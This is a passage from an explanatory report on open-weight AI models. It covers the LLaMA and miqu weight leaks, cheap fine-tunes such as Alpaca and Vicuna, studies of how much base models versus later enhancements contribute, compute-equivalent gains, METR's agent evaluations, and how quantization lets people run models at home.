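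SDXL, a larger model that Stability released in July 2023, proved popular, and NovelAI built its third image model on it. According to *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024), the company spent about 75,000 hours on H100 chips and used more computation than SDXL's original training run. At $2 an hour, that would cost $150,000, so fine-tuning on this scale is not a cheap enhancement. Starting from SDXL still let NovelAI get coherent pictures quickly. The company had changed how the model handles noise, so at first it produced only static, but the pictures were coherent after half an hour on 256 chips. Those 128 chip-hours were about 0.2% of the total. The rest went on adapting the model to anime and on later stages with better data.

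This time the weights stayed private. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous user guide, has sections on why the model was so much better than local models, whether local models would ever catch up, and whether NovelAI would support custom LoRA files, which anyone with SDXL could already use at home. By late 2024, home users had strong anime models such as Pony Diffusion and Illustrious, which were community fine-tunes of SDXL and so again built on a base model that Stability had paid for.

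Stable Diffusion 3 showed that a licence can put people off even when they can download the weights. Stability released a medium-sized version in June 2024 with limits on commercial use, and Civitai temporarily banned it and anything built on it because the terms were unclear. Users also shared pictures it had made of badly deformed people lying on grass. Stability loosened the licence in July, but in August a new company, Black Forest Labs, whose founders included Rombach, Blattmann and Esser, released a stronger model called Flux, and much of the community moved to it. Flux had 12 billion weights, so many home users had to compress it to run it.

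By then, training a model like the original Stable Diffusion had become far cheaper. Clark reported that the start-up Mosaic got the cost down to $160,000 within months and below $50,000 by May 2023. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025) describes a model with 1.16 billion weights that cost $1,890 to train and was competitive with much more expensive ones. Pilz and colleagues call this the "access effect". Most hobbyists still built on weights from well-funded developers, because they wanted models as good as the newest releases, which kept improving. These weights included Qwen-Image, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use.

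Black Forest Labs never released the weights of all its models. The first Flux came in three versions: one free for anyone to use, one for non-commercial use and a stronger one available only as a service. In the third generation, from July 2026, Flux.3 itself is proprietary, while a version called Klein, German for "small", has a community licence.

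## 2023 and 2024: the leaks of LLaMA and of Mistral's miqu

At the start of 2023, people working with language models still had no equivalent of Stable Diffusion. Meta nearly supplied one on 24 February, when it announced LLaMA, a family of base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Only approved applicants could download them, for non-commercial research. A week later, someone leaked all four models to the public.

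### What Meta had built

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that training the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 2,048 A100 chips. That is just over a million chip-hours, or about $2 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The smaller models were more unusual. Earlier research had recommended training a model with 10 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens to get the best performance from a fixed training budget. Meta trained its 7-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving. Training a larger model to the same performance would have cost less, but a smaller model is cheaper for everyone who later runs it. The 13-billion-weight model beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the weights, and it ran on a single chip.

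### From the release to the senators' letter

Meta promised in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) to consider applications for access case by case from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories. CyberScoop reported that on 3 March a user of a public message board posted a link to a torrent of the weights, and that copies spread quickly. A torrent lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

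Meta did not deny the leak. On 6 March it said it would keep sharing models with approved researchers, as Nellis reported in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, and acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It also began asking websites to remove copies. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down a program for downloading the weights. The next day GitHub removed the program and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in all. The removals made the weights harder to find but could not erase the copies people already had.

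On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread because so little protected them. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. The senators accepted that open models can help safety research and competition, but thought a company could respond to abuse more effectively if it kept control of the model.

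They also complained that LLaMA did little to refuse harmful requests. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. A raw base model would be expected to comply, because it has had no training in refusing. VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Meta responded by reaffirming its commitment to open science.

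### Alpaca and Vicuna

Willison thought LLaMA's biggest weakness was its lack of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A Stanford team fixed this for the smallest model by 13 March, seventeen days after Meta's announcement.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave examples from this set to text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, and had it write more in the same style, which produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500 in API charges. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data for three hours on eight A100s, which cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89, though this is weak evidence about how the two compare on harder tasks.

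On 30 March a group from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities announced a second chatbot, in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). They adapted Stanford's training code and trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing website. Vicuna learned from whole conversations, cut into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, whereas Alpaca had learned from single exchanges of up to 512. The training adjusted the model only for its predictions of the chatbot's side. It took one day on eight A100s and cost about $300, because the group rented spot instances, spare machines that a cloud company offers at a discount but can reclaim at any time. At ordinary prices, it would have cost about $1,000.

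Both sums are tiny beside the cost of the base models:

| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
| Chip-hours to pretrain the base | 82,432 | 135,168 |
| Chip-hours to fine-tune | 24 | 192 |
| Ratio of chip-hours | About 3,400 to 1 | About 700 to 1 |
| Cost of the enhancement | Under $600, including data | About $300, with free data |
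| Pretraining cost at $4 per chip-hour | About $330,000 | About $540,000 |
| Ratio of costs | About 550 to 1 | About 1,800 to 1 |

The $4 price comes from Alpaca's fine-tuning bill. That price makes Vicuna look cheaper than it was, because Vicuna's $300 cost reflects a discount that the pretraining figure lacks. At Vicuna's full price of $1,000, the ratio is about 540 to 1, close to Alpaca's.

These ratios leave out much of the cost on both sides. Meta estimated that it used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop the whole family, or about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $28 million at the same price. Neither chatbot's budget includes researchers' salaries. The training data also depended on a second expensive base model, since OpenAI's systems generated the answers in both datasets. Alpaca's team could not have built such a model and paid $500 to use one.

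### Whether these projects needed the leak

The Stanford team had authorised access to LLaMA, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. The universities behind Vicuna were also the kind of applicant Meta had invited. Meta (2023) later counted more than 100,000 requests for official access, though it did not say how many it had granted. If nobody had posted the torrent, both chatbots would probably still have appeared that spring in much the same form.

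The leak did more for people outside universities and laboratories. Stanford published Alpaca's data and training recipe, so anyone with the weights could skip the $500 step of generating the data and repeat the fine-tuning for under $100. On 10 March, a week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software that let hobbyists run LLaMA at home on ordinary computers. Unaffiliated programmers with no research record would have had difficulty qualifying for Meta's programme, so the leaked file was their only realistic source of the weights.

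Stanford tried to respect Meta's restrictions. It asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights, and later offered a "weight diff" under a non-commercial licence. A weight diff holds only the changes made in fine-tuning (Alpaca's weights minus LLaMA's), so a user has to add LLaMA's weights back to get a working model. If a weight is 0.20 in LLaMA and 0.21 in Alpaca, the file contains 0.01. Stanford could therefore share its own work without distributing Meta's weights. But the diff also worked with a leaked copy of LLaMA, so once the torrent was public, this precaution no longer limited who could use Alpaca.

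Stanford also closed its public demo of Alpaca, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. People could no longer use Stanford's copy, but they still had the recipe and the data.

These projects suggest that the base model had been the missing input, whether teams got LLaMA by approval or by torrent. Taori and colleagues named two obstacles to building a good instruction-following model on an academic budget, which were getting a strong pretrained model and getting good training data. They credited LLaMA with removing the first, and addressed the second by adapting a method that other researchers had published before LLaMA's release. Open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B were also available before LLaMA, but Taori and colleagues knew of no easily accessible model that came close to OpenAI's. Once they had LLaMA, the remaining work took less than three weeks.

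### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use. The released versions had 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and all were trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training the largest took about 1.7 million chip-hours (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Meta also trained a version with 34 billion weights but held it back for lack of time to test its safety thoroughly.

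The licence mattered most to companies. A hobbyist could ignore the terms of the first LLaMA with little risk, but a company that built a product on leaked weights could expect a copyright claim. Llama 2 removed that obstacle for nearly all companies. The main exception was that a business whose services already had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission (Fortune, 2023). The terms on Meta's download page also barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 in 2024, on condition that users credit Llama.

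Meta also did post-training, publishing versions tuned for conversation alongside the base models. The *Llama 2* paper describes this tuning as several months of work with substantial computing and annotation costs. People who downloaded the tuned versions no longer needed to make their own Alpaca to get a usable assistant. They could adapt Meta's, or start from the base model if they thought they could do better. In August, LMSYS rebuilt Vicuna on Llama 2.

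By then the leaked weights had lost most of their value. Llama 2 was better and legal to use, and official access had become much easier, although downloaders still had to submit contact details and accept the licence. The leak did not make Meta more secretive, at least not then. It is unclear whether the leak made the company more willing to publish openly or it would have done so anyway.

### The miqu leak

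The next well-known leak came around 28 January 2024, when a user calling themselves Miqu Dev publicly posted a language model named miqu-1-70b without explaining its origin. Its instructions for formatting prompts matched those of Mistral, a French start-up, and some people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model as a publicity stunt.

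Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak within days. VentureBeat quotes him as blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The model was old, and the leaked copy was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a copy's source. The watermark didn't prevent the leak or make the copy unusable. Mistral did not seek to have the files removed. Mensch instead suggested in a public comment that the poster consider crediting the company.

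Mensch also said that Mistral retrained Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, because it wanted to offer a few early customers something quickly. That training finished on the day in September 2023 when the company released Mistral 7B, a small model of its own. Mistral had the staff and hardware to pretrain models, and was doing so at the time, but it still found that starting from Meta's weights was the fastest way to get a large one. A strong base model can save a mid-resourced company time even when the company could eventually build its own.

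The leaked files were convenient for running the model but hard to modify, because most training and merging software expected 16-bit weights. One user soon published a version expanded to 16 bits. Expanding the weights did not restore the precision lost in quantization. A weight rounded from 0.317 to 0.32, for example, would still be 0.32. The rounded weights were still good enough for users to merge miqu with other models, as hobbyists had done with NovelAI's leaked image model. Merging was easier because miqu was based on Llama 2, an open model that hundreds of other fine-tuned models also used as their base.

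### What the leaks added to lawful open models

A leak matters most when nothing comparable is legally available. For LLaMA, the two papers by Meta's researchers allow a rough comparison on MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | How outsiders could get the weights | Weights | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Open release, February 2022 | 20 billion | 33.6% |
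| Flan-T5-XXL (Google) | Open release, October 2022 | 11 billion | 55.1% |
| LLaMA | Gated release, February 2023; leak, March 2023 | 65 billion | 63.4% |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi) | Open release, May 2023 | 40 billion | 55.4% |
| MPT (MosaicML) | Open release, June 2023 | 30 billion | 46.9% |
| Llama 2 | Licensed release, July 2023 | 70 billion | 68.9% |

At the time of the leak, LLaMA was about 8 points ahead of Flan-T5-XXL, the strongest openly available model in these comparisons. This understates the difference, because Google had already fine-tuned Flan-T5 on instructions, while LLaMA was a base model. When Meta briefly fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model in a similar way, its score rose to 68.9%, nearly 14 points ahead of Flan-T5-XXL. Falcon and MPT did not close the gap, and the lead lasted about four and a half months, until Llama 2 overtook the leaked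 model.

For the small models that most hobbyists could run, the leak brought no clear gain in knowledge over what they could already download. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA behind Alpaca scored only 35.1% on the multiple-choice test, far below Flan-T5-XXL and barely above GPT-NeoX-20B. But it was a more convenient starting point for a chatbot, because it did about as well as GPT-NeoX with a third of the weights and could learn to write long, fluent answers. Flan-T5 had trained largely on academic exercises with short answers, which suits a multiple-choice test better than a conversation.

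Miqu's advantage was smaller. Mistral had released Mixtral, its strongest open model, in December 2023. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral in most of the community's first tests and came second only to GPT-4 in one. These were a few informal tests from the week of the leak, so they are weak evidence for the excited talk of an open rival to GPT-4 that followed. In April 2024, less than three months after the leak, Meta released Llama 3, and anyone could legally download a strong model with 70 billion weights.

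Both leaked models were well short of the best models at the time. OpenAI announced GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU, eleven days after the LLaMA torrent appeared, and Mistral had already replaced the model leaked as miqu. These cases are a poor guide to what would happen if a leading closed model's weights leaked. The gap between that model and the best open one could be much wider, and hobbyists might not have the hardware to run it.

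## 2023 and 2024: measuring what the base model supplies and what the enhancement adds

A month after LLaMA leaked, the Google engineer Luke Sernau warned his colleagues in a memo that cheap fine-tuning was wiping out the company's lead in AI. The memo circulated inside Google in early April 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and became public on 4 May, when Patel and Ahmad published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). They disagreed with it, but many people in the industry had begun to share Sernau's view. Over the following year, several research teams tried to measure how much of a system's ability came from its base model and how much from later improvements.

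### The "no moat" memo

Sernau pointed to chatbots like Vicuna, which a few academics had built for hundreds of dollars. He wrote that outsiders were getting results with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to match with $10 million and 540 billion weights.

Much of Sernau's argument rested on LoRA. A LoRA add-on cost about $100 to train and usually took less than a day. People could also stack add-ons, so one person could teach a model to follow instructions and another could add dialogue or tool use. A single add-on of rank 8 can make only fairly simple changes to a weight matrix, but ten added together can reach rank 80, which allows more complex changes. Google lost any such accumulated improvements whenever it trained a new large model from scratch. Sernau concluded that a small model improved every few days would eventually overtake a large one improved slowly.

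In the memo, Sernau also credits "access to a sufficiently high-quality model" with starting the boom in both open image and open language models. So he thought a base model was still necessary, but that it only had to be good enough and fine-tuning would make up the difference.

His evidence that open models were catching up came largely from people's ratings of chatbots. For example, when users compared ChatGPT with Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that cost $100 to train, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

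### What the imitation models learned

Later in May, the researchers who had built Koala published a much less hopeful study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They tested imitation, which means fine-tuning a weaker model on the outputs of a commercial one. They trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

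About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on more conversations hardly raised these ratings, and it left scores on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects flat or lower.

The team also tried a narrower dataset. They gave ChatGPT examples of short factual questions and had it write 6,000 more with answers, in the style of a test called Natural Questions. The scores on that test, where ChatGPT got 31, were:

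| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The crowd workers had missed the imitation models' weak factual knowledge because the models copied ChatGPT's style so well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, an untuned LLaMA model did so only 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model answered a technical question in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

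Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to the amount of data. Pretraining uses at least a thousand times more text than their imitation datasets, so they did not expect fine-tuning to supply the missing knowledge. They added that training a model to repeat facts it never learned may teach it to guess. They found that scores did rise steadily with the size of the base model, and concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

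The paper's table shows more mixed results for a single task. Without fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher than the 7-billion one. The targeted data added 5 points to the smaller model and 7 to the larger, closing most of the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT. So Sernau was roughly right about narrow tasks for which someone can cheaply generate data, but the broad equality with ChatGPT he described was mostly a similarity of style.

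The study tested only simple imitation, and Gudibande and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning or better-chosen data might do more. Developers later had much more success with distillation by training stronger base models on long step-by-step reasoning.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If fine-tuning adds so little knowledge, a small amount of it might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this the same month by fine-tuning the largest LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and prepared the other 250 by hand. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, or one for every 1.9 million used to pretrain LLaMA.

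People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and they tended to prefer it to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, fine-tuning mainly teaches a model which style and format to use with people.

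But their main evidence was again people's preferences. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tests with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the LIMA model scored 14.7% and the mathematics model 46.5%. When they had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24%.

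They then varied the number of examples. After about 100, a model had mostly stopped making formatting mistakes, but its reasoning kept improving. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D according to a power law

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for example, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. Better base models stayed ahead at every amount of data, and larger models often gained more from extra examples. A thousand examples are therefore enough to make a good base model pleasant to use, but to make it good at a difficult task, people need more data and still benefit from a better base.

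In 2026 Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave the hypothesis an exact form in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model's weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program's length includes any prompt, training data or LoRA weights, but not the model itself or standard software. If a short program reaches a high score, the model already holds most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length, so the team tried many prompts, small datasets and LoRA add-ons and recorded the shortest program that reached each score.

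A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of text) was enough to bring the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model to 72.2% on GSM8K. The three pretrained models tested had scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation.

They also ran the search on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at different stages of its training. With random weights, they could reach a score of at most 1.1% by any method. After pretraining, they could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference, which suggests that post-training had mostly made existing ability far easier to use.

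It also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. That may overstate the effect, because the post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems. The comparison with random weights is also more extreme than any choice a developer faces, since a small company normally chooses between two pretrained models.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that pretraining sets the true ceiling on a model's performance, which no post-training can raise. The measurements above show that pretraining supplies most of the ability on these tasks and that a small amount of later training brings out much of it. They don't establish that ceiling, because Raghavendra and colleagues kept getting better reasoning from more examples and did not find where the improvement stopped.

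### How to estimate a compute-equivalent gain

Program length shows how little people have to add to a pretrained model, but not how the benefit compares with that of more pretraining. Davidson and colleagues made that comparison in December 2023 with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as the enhancement. Measuring this factor directly can require a very expensive training run, so they used results that others had published. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model of the same family without it. In such cases, the gain is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's.

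In 2021, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 as a verifier, which estimates whether a proposed solution to a grade-school math problem is correct. The original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With this method, a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion weights beat the 175-billion-weight version, which had only ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems.

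Both versions trained on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their sizes. Davidson and colleagues put this ratio at about 26, which corresponds to 6.7 billion weights for the smaller model. The verifier therefore had a gain of more than 26 on this test.

Training the verifier took little compute. The training data contained 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. At about 200 tokens per solution, that is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. But answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system had to write 100 solutions and then check all of them.

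Some published results don't include a larger model that the enhanced one outperforms. In these cases, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In one study, training verifiers on people's judgements of each step in a solution, instead of only the final answer, added 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute had gained 20 points, so they estimated that the improvement was equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

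Some of their other estimates are:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
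| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Verifier choosing from 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

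### Doubts about the estimates

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does well. A high gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test, which makes any enhancement look large by comparison. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million for Minerva on one mathematics test when the model also took the most common of many answers, and they called some of their Minerva figures implausibly high.

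The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting can depend heavily on the models used. The figure of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, which were all trained on the same 780 billion tokens. That was too few for the largest model, so it was weaker than its training compute would suggest and easier for a smaller model with a better prompt to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with results from Anthropic's models, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. On an eighth, the larger model had done worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful result. Most of these tests also involved less mathematics, the area where chain-of-thought prompting helps most.

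People usually combine several enhancements, and multiplying their separate gains would probably greatly overstate the total. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the non-profit SaferAI, tried to extend the analysis to forecast how gains would grow over time. They found that the data was insufficient and that the forecast would require experiments, particularly on how well different enhancements combine.

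### What a large gain does for a weak model

If a gain of 20 is real, though, the enhanced version of Toolformer's base model, GPT-J, is equivalent to a model trained with 20 times as much compute. GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, so the equivalent is 3 × 10²³, about what GPT-3 took. Toolformer did beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a common estimate that Davidson and colleagues use, which is still 67 times the figure for the enhanced GPT-J.

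To turn this into scores, imagine a test on which every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and on which GPT-J gets 20:

| Model | Compute equivalent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.5 × 10²² | 20 |
| GPT-J with a gain of 20 | 3 × 10²³ | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 51 |
| GPT-4 with a gain of 20 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 64 |

The enhancement adds 13 points to GPT-J, but GPT-J started 31 points behind GPT-4. If GPT-4's owner uses the same technique and also gains 13 points, the gap returns to 31. It may end up wider, since larger models often gain more.

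An enhancement can improve a model by more than the gap between two base models. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, a version with 1.3 billion weights beat the original 175-billion-weight version on three language tests, which implies a gain equivalent to making the model more than 130 times larger. A small developer can therefore overtake a much stronger base model if that model's owner hasn't enhanced it for the same task. But the lead lasts only until the owner applies the technique too, as OpenAI did with its largest version.

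### METR's agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Davidson and colleagues had to combine results from unrelated studies, but in March 2024 METR reported a more direct comparison, using agents on a single set of 195 tasks. These included fixing faulty servers, writing small programs, researching questions on the web and estimating quantities. Unusually for an outside group, METR could use the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions.

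| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, up to June 2023 | METR's simplest scaffold | From 5% to 30% |
| METR's own improvements | The June 2023 version of GPT-4 | From 30% to 38% |
| Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 | METR's most advanced scaffold | About the same gain as from OpenAI's post-training |

METR's improvements included better prompts and tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. METR also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The improvements took considerable work, but the 8-point gain could have been due to chance. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a poorly designed enhancement can also lower performance.

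These results complicate the idea that the base model matters most, because post-training helped about as much as moving to the next generation of model. But OpenAI did this post-training itself, with far more staff and data than most outsiders have. Someone who starts with a model its developer has already trained well may be able to add only the smaller gain. Most people who download an open-weight model are in this position, because these models usually come in a version that has already been trained this way.

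The size of each effect is uncertain. METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to act as an agent, and more work might have raised its 5% score. METR also chose tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between these agents. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service, and full access to the weights might have made its improvements larger. The comparison between generations is also not purely between base models, because OpenAI had post-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo as well.

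### Newer estimates for reasoning models and scaffolds

The largest enhancement since GPT-4 has been training models to reason at length before they answer. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from this training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which compares OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute would have been needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, matching o1 would have taken about 9 times as much as GPT-4o had used.

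Across several models and tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Users could turn extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain could be roughly divided between training and longer thinking. About half seemed to come from each, and the longer thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, so all these figures are very uncertain.

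Reasoning also helped more widely than most earlier enhancements. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, though benchmarks tend to favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. OpenAI later relied on this kind of training even more. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A developer with a strong post-training programme can therefore do better with a smaller base model.

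More recent evidence on scaffolds agrees with METR's earlier result. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's standard scaffolds with those Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It compares them by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. Neither company's scaffold gave its model, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5, a longer time horizon than METR's did. One of METR's scaffolds is a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Once a model has been trained to work as an agent, an outsider can apparently get most of this kind of performance from a scaffold that any competent programmer could write.

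## 2023 onwards: quantization and the tools that let people run open weights

In March 2023, the weights of the largest LLaMA model took up about 130 gigabytes, while the best gaming cards had 24 gigabytes of memory. The model uses every weight to generate each token, so reading them from a home disk at 5 gigabytes a second would take 26 seconds per token. The weights therefore have to be in fast memory, and many people who had downloaded them did not have enough.

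### How much memory a model needs

The rule for the weights is simple:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

LLaMA's 65 billion weights take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 32.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 16-bit version needs two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips, while the 4-bit version fits on one 48-gigabyte workstation card.

The model also needs working memory for its context, the text it has processed and generated so far. At each layer, it stores two lists of numbers per token to avoid recomputing them. The largest LLaMA has 80 layers, and each list holds 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes per number. That comes to 2 × 80 × 8,192 × 2, or about 2.6 million bytes per token. A full context of 2,048 tokens takes 5.4 gigabytes, which brings the 4-bit total to about 38 gigabytes.

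Epoch AI made a similar calculation for Nvidia's gaming cards. It allowed 0.54 bytes for each 4-bit weight, 6.6 gigabytes for a context of about 8,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes for other software. On these assumptions, an RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes can hold a model of about 27 billion weights, and an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes can hold about 40 billion. Reasoning models often write much more than 8,000 tokens. A context of 20,000 tokens takes about 15 gigabytes, which cuts the limit for the RTX 5090 to roughly 25 billion weights.

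### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with one of a small number of allowed values. Four bits can represent 16 values, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program takes a block of weights, finds the largest and divides the whole block by a scale that turns this largest weight into 7 or −7. It then rounds every result and stores the whole numbers along with the scale. To use the weights, it multiplies by the scale again. In this block of four, the scale is 0.1:

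| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Rounded | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| −0.70 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.7 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its block much less accurate. If the last weight were 7.0 instead of 0.04, the scale would be 1, and 0.31 and 0.12 would both round to zero. Small blocks, commonly of 32 to 128 weights, reduce the number of weights an outlier affects, but they require more scales. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. Some methods keep the outliers at higher precision instead. Another method, AWQ, runs sample text through the model to find which weights multiply large inputs, then rescales those weights so that rounding affects them less.

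GPTQ, which researchers in Austria and Switzerland published in October 2022, corrects errors as it goes. It also runs sample text through the model and records which inputs tend to rise and fall together. It then rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts those it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the error. For two weights whose inputs vary by the same amount, the adjustment is

new w₂ = w₂ + r × (w₁ − rounded w₁)

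where r is the correlation between the two inputs. Suppose the inputs are almost identical, so r is close to 1, and the allowed values are 0.1 apart. Weights of 0.34 and 0.33 would each round to 0.3, for a total of 0.6 instead of 0.67. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.3, raises the second to 0.37 and rounds that to 0.4. The total is now 0.7, and the error has fallen from 0.07 to 0.03.

GPTQ could quantize a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one chip. At 3 bits per weight, such a model takes up about 66 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, whereas BLOOM at 16 bits had needed five.

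### What the model loses
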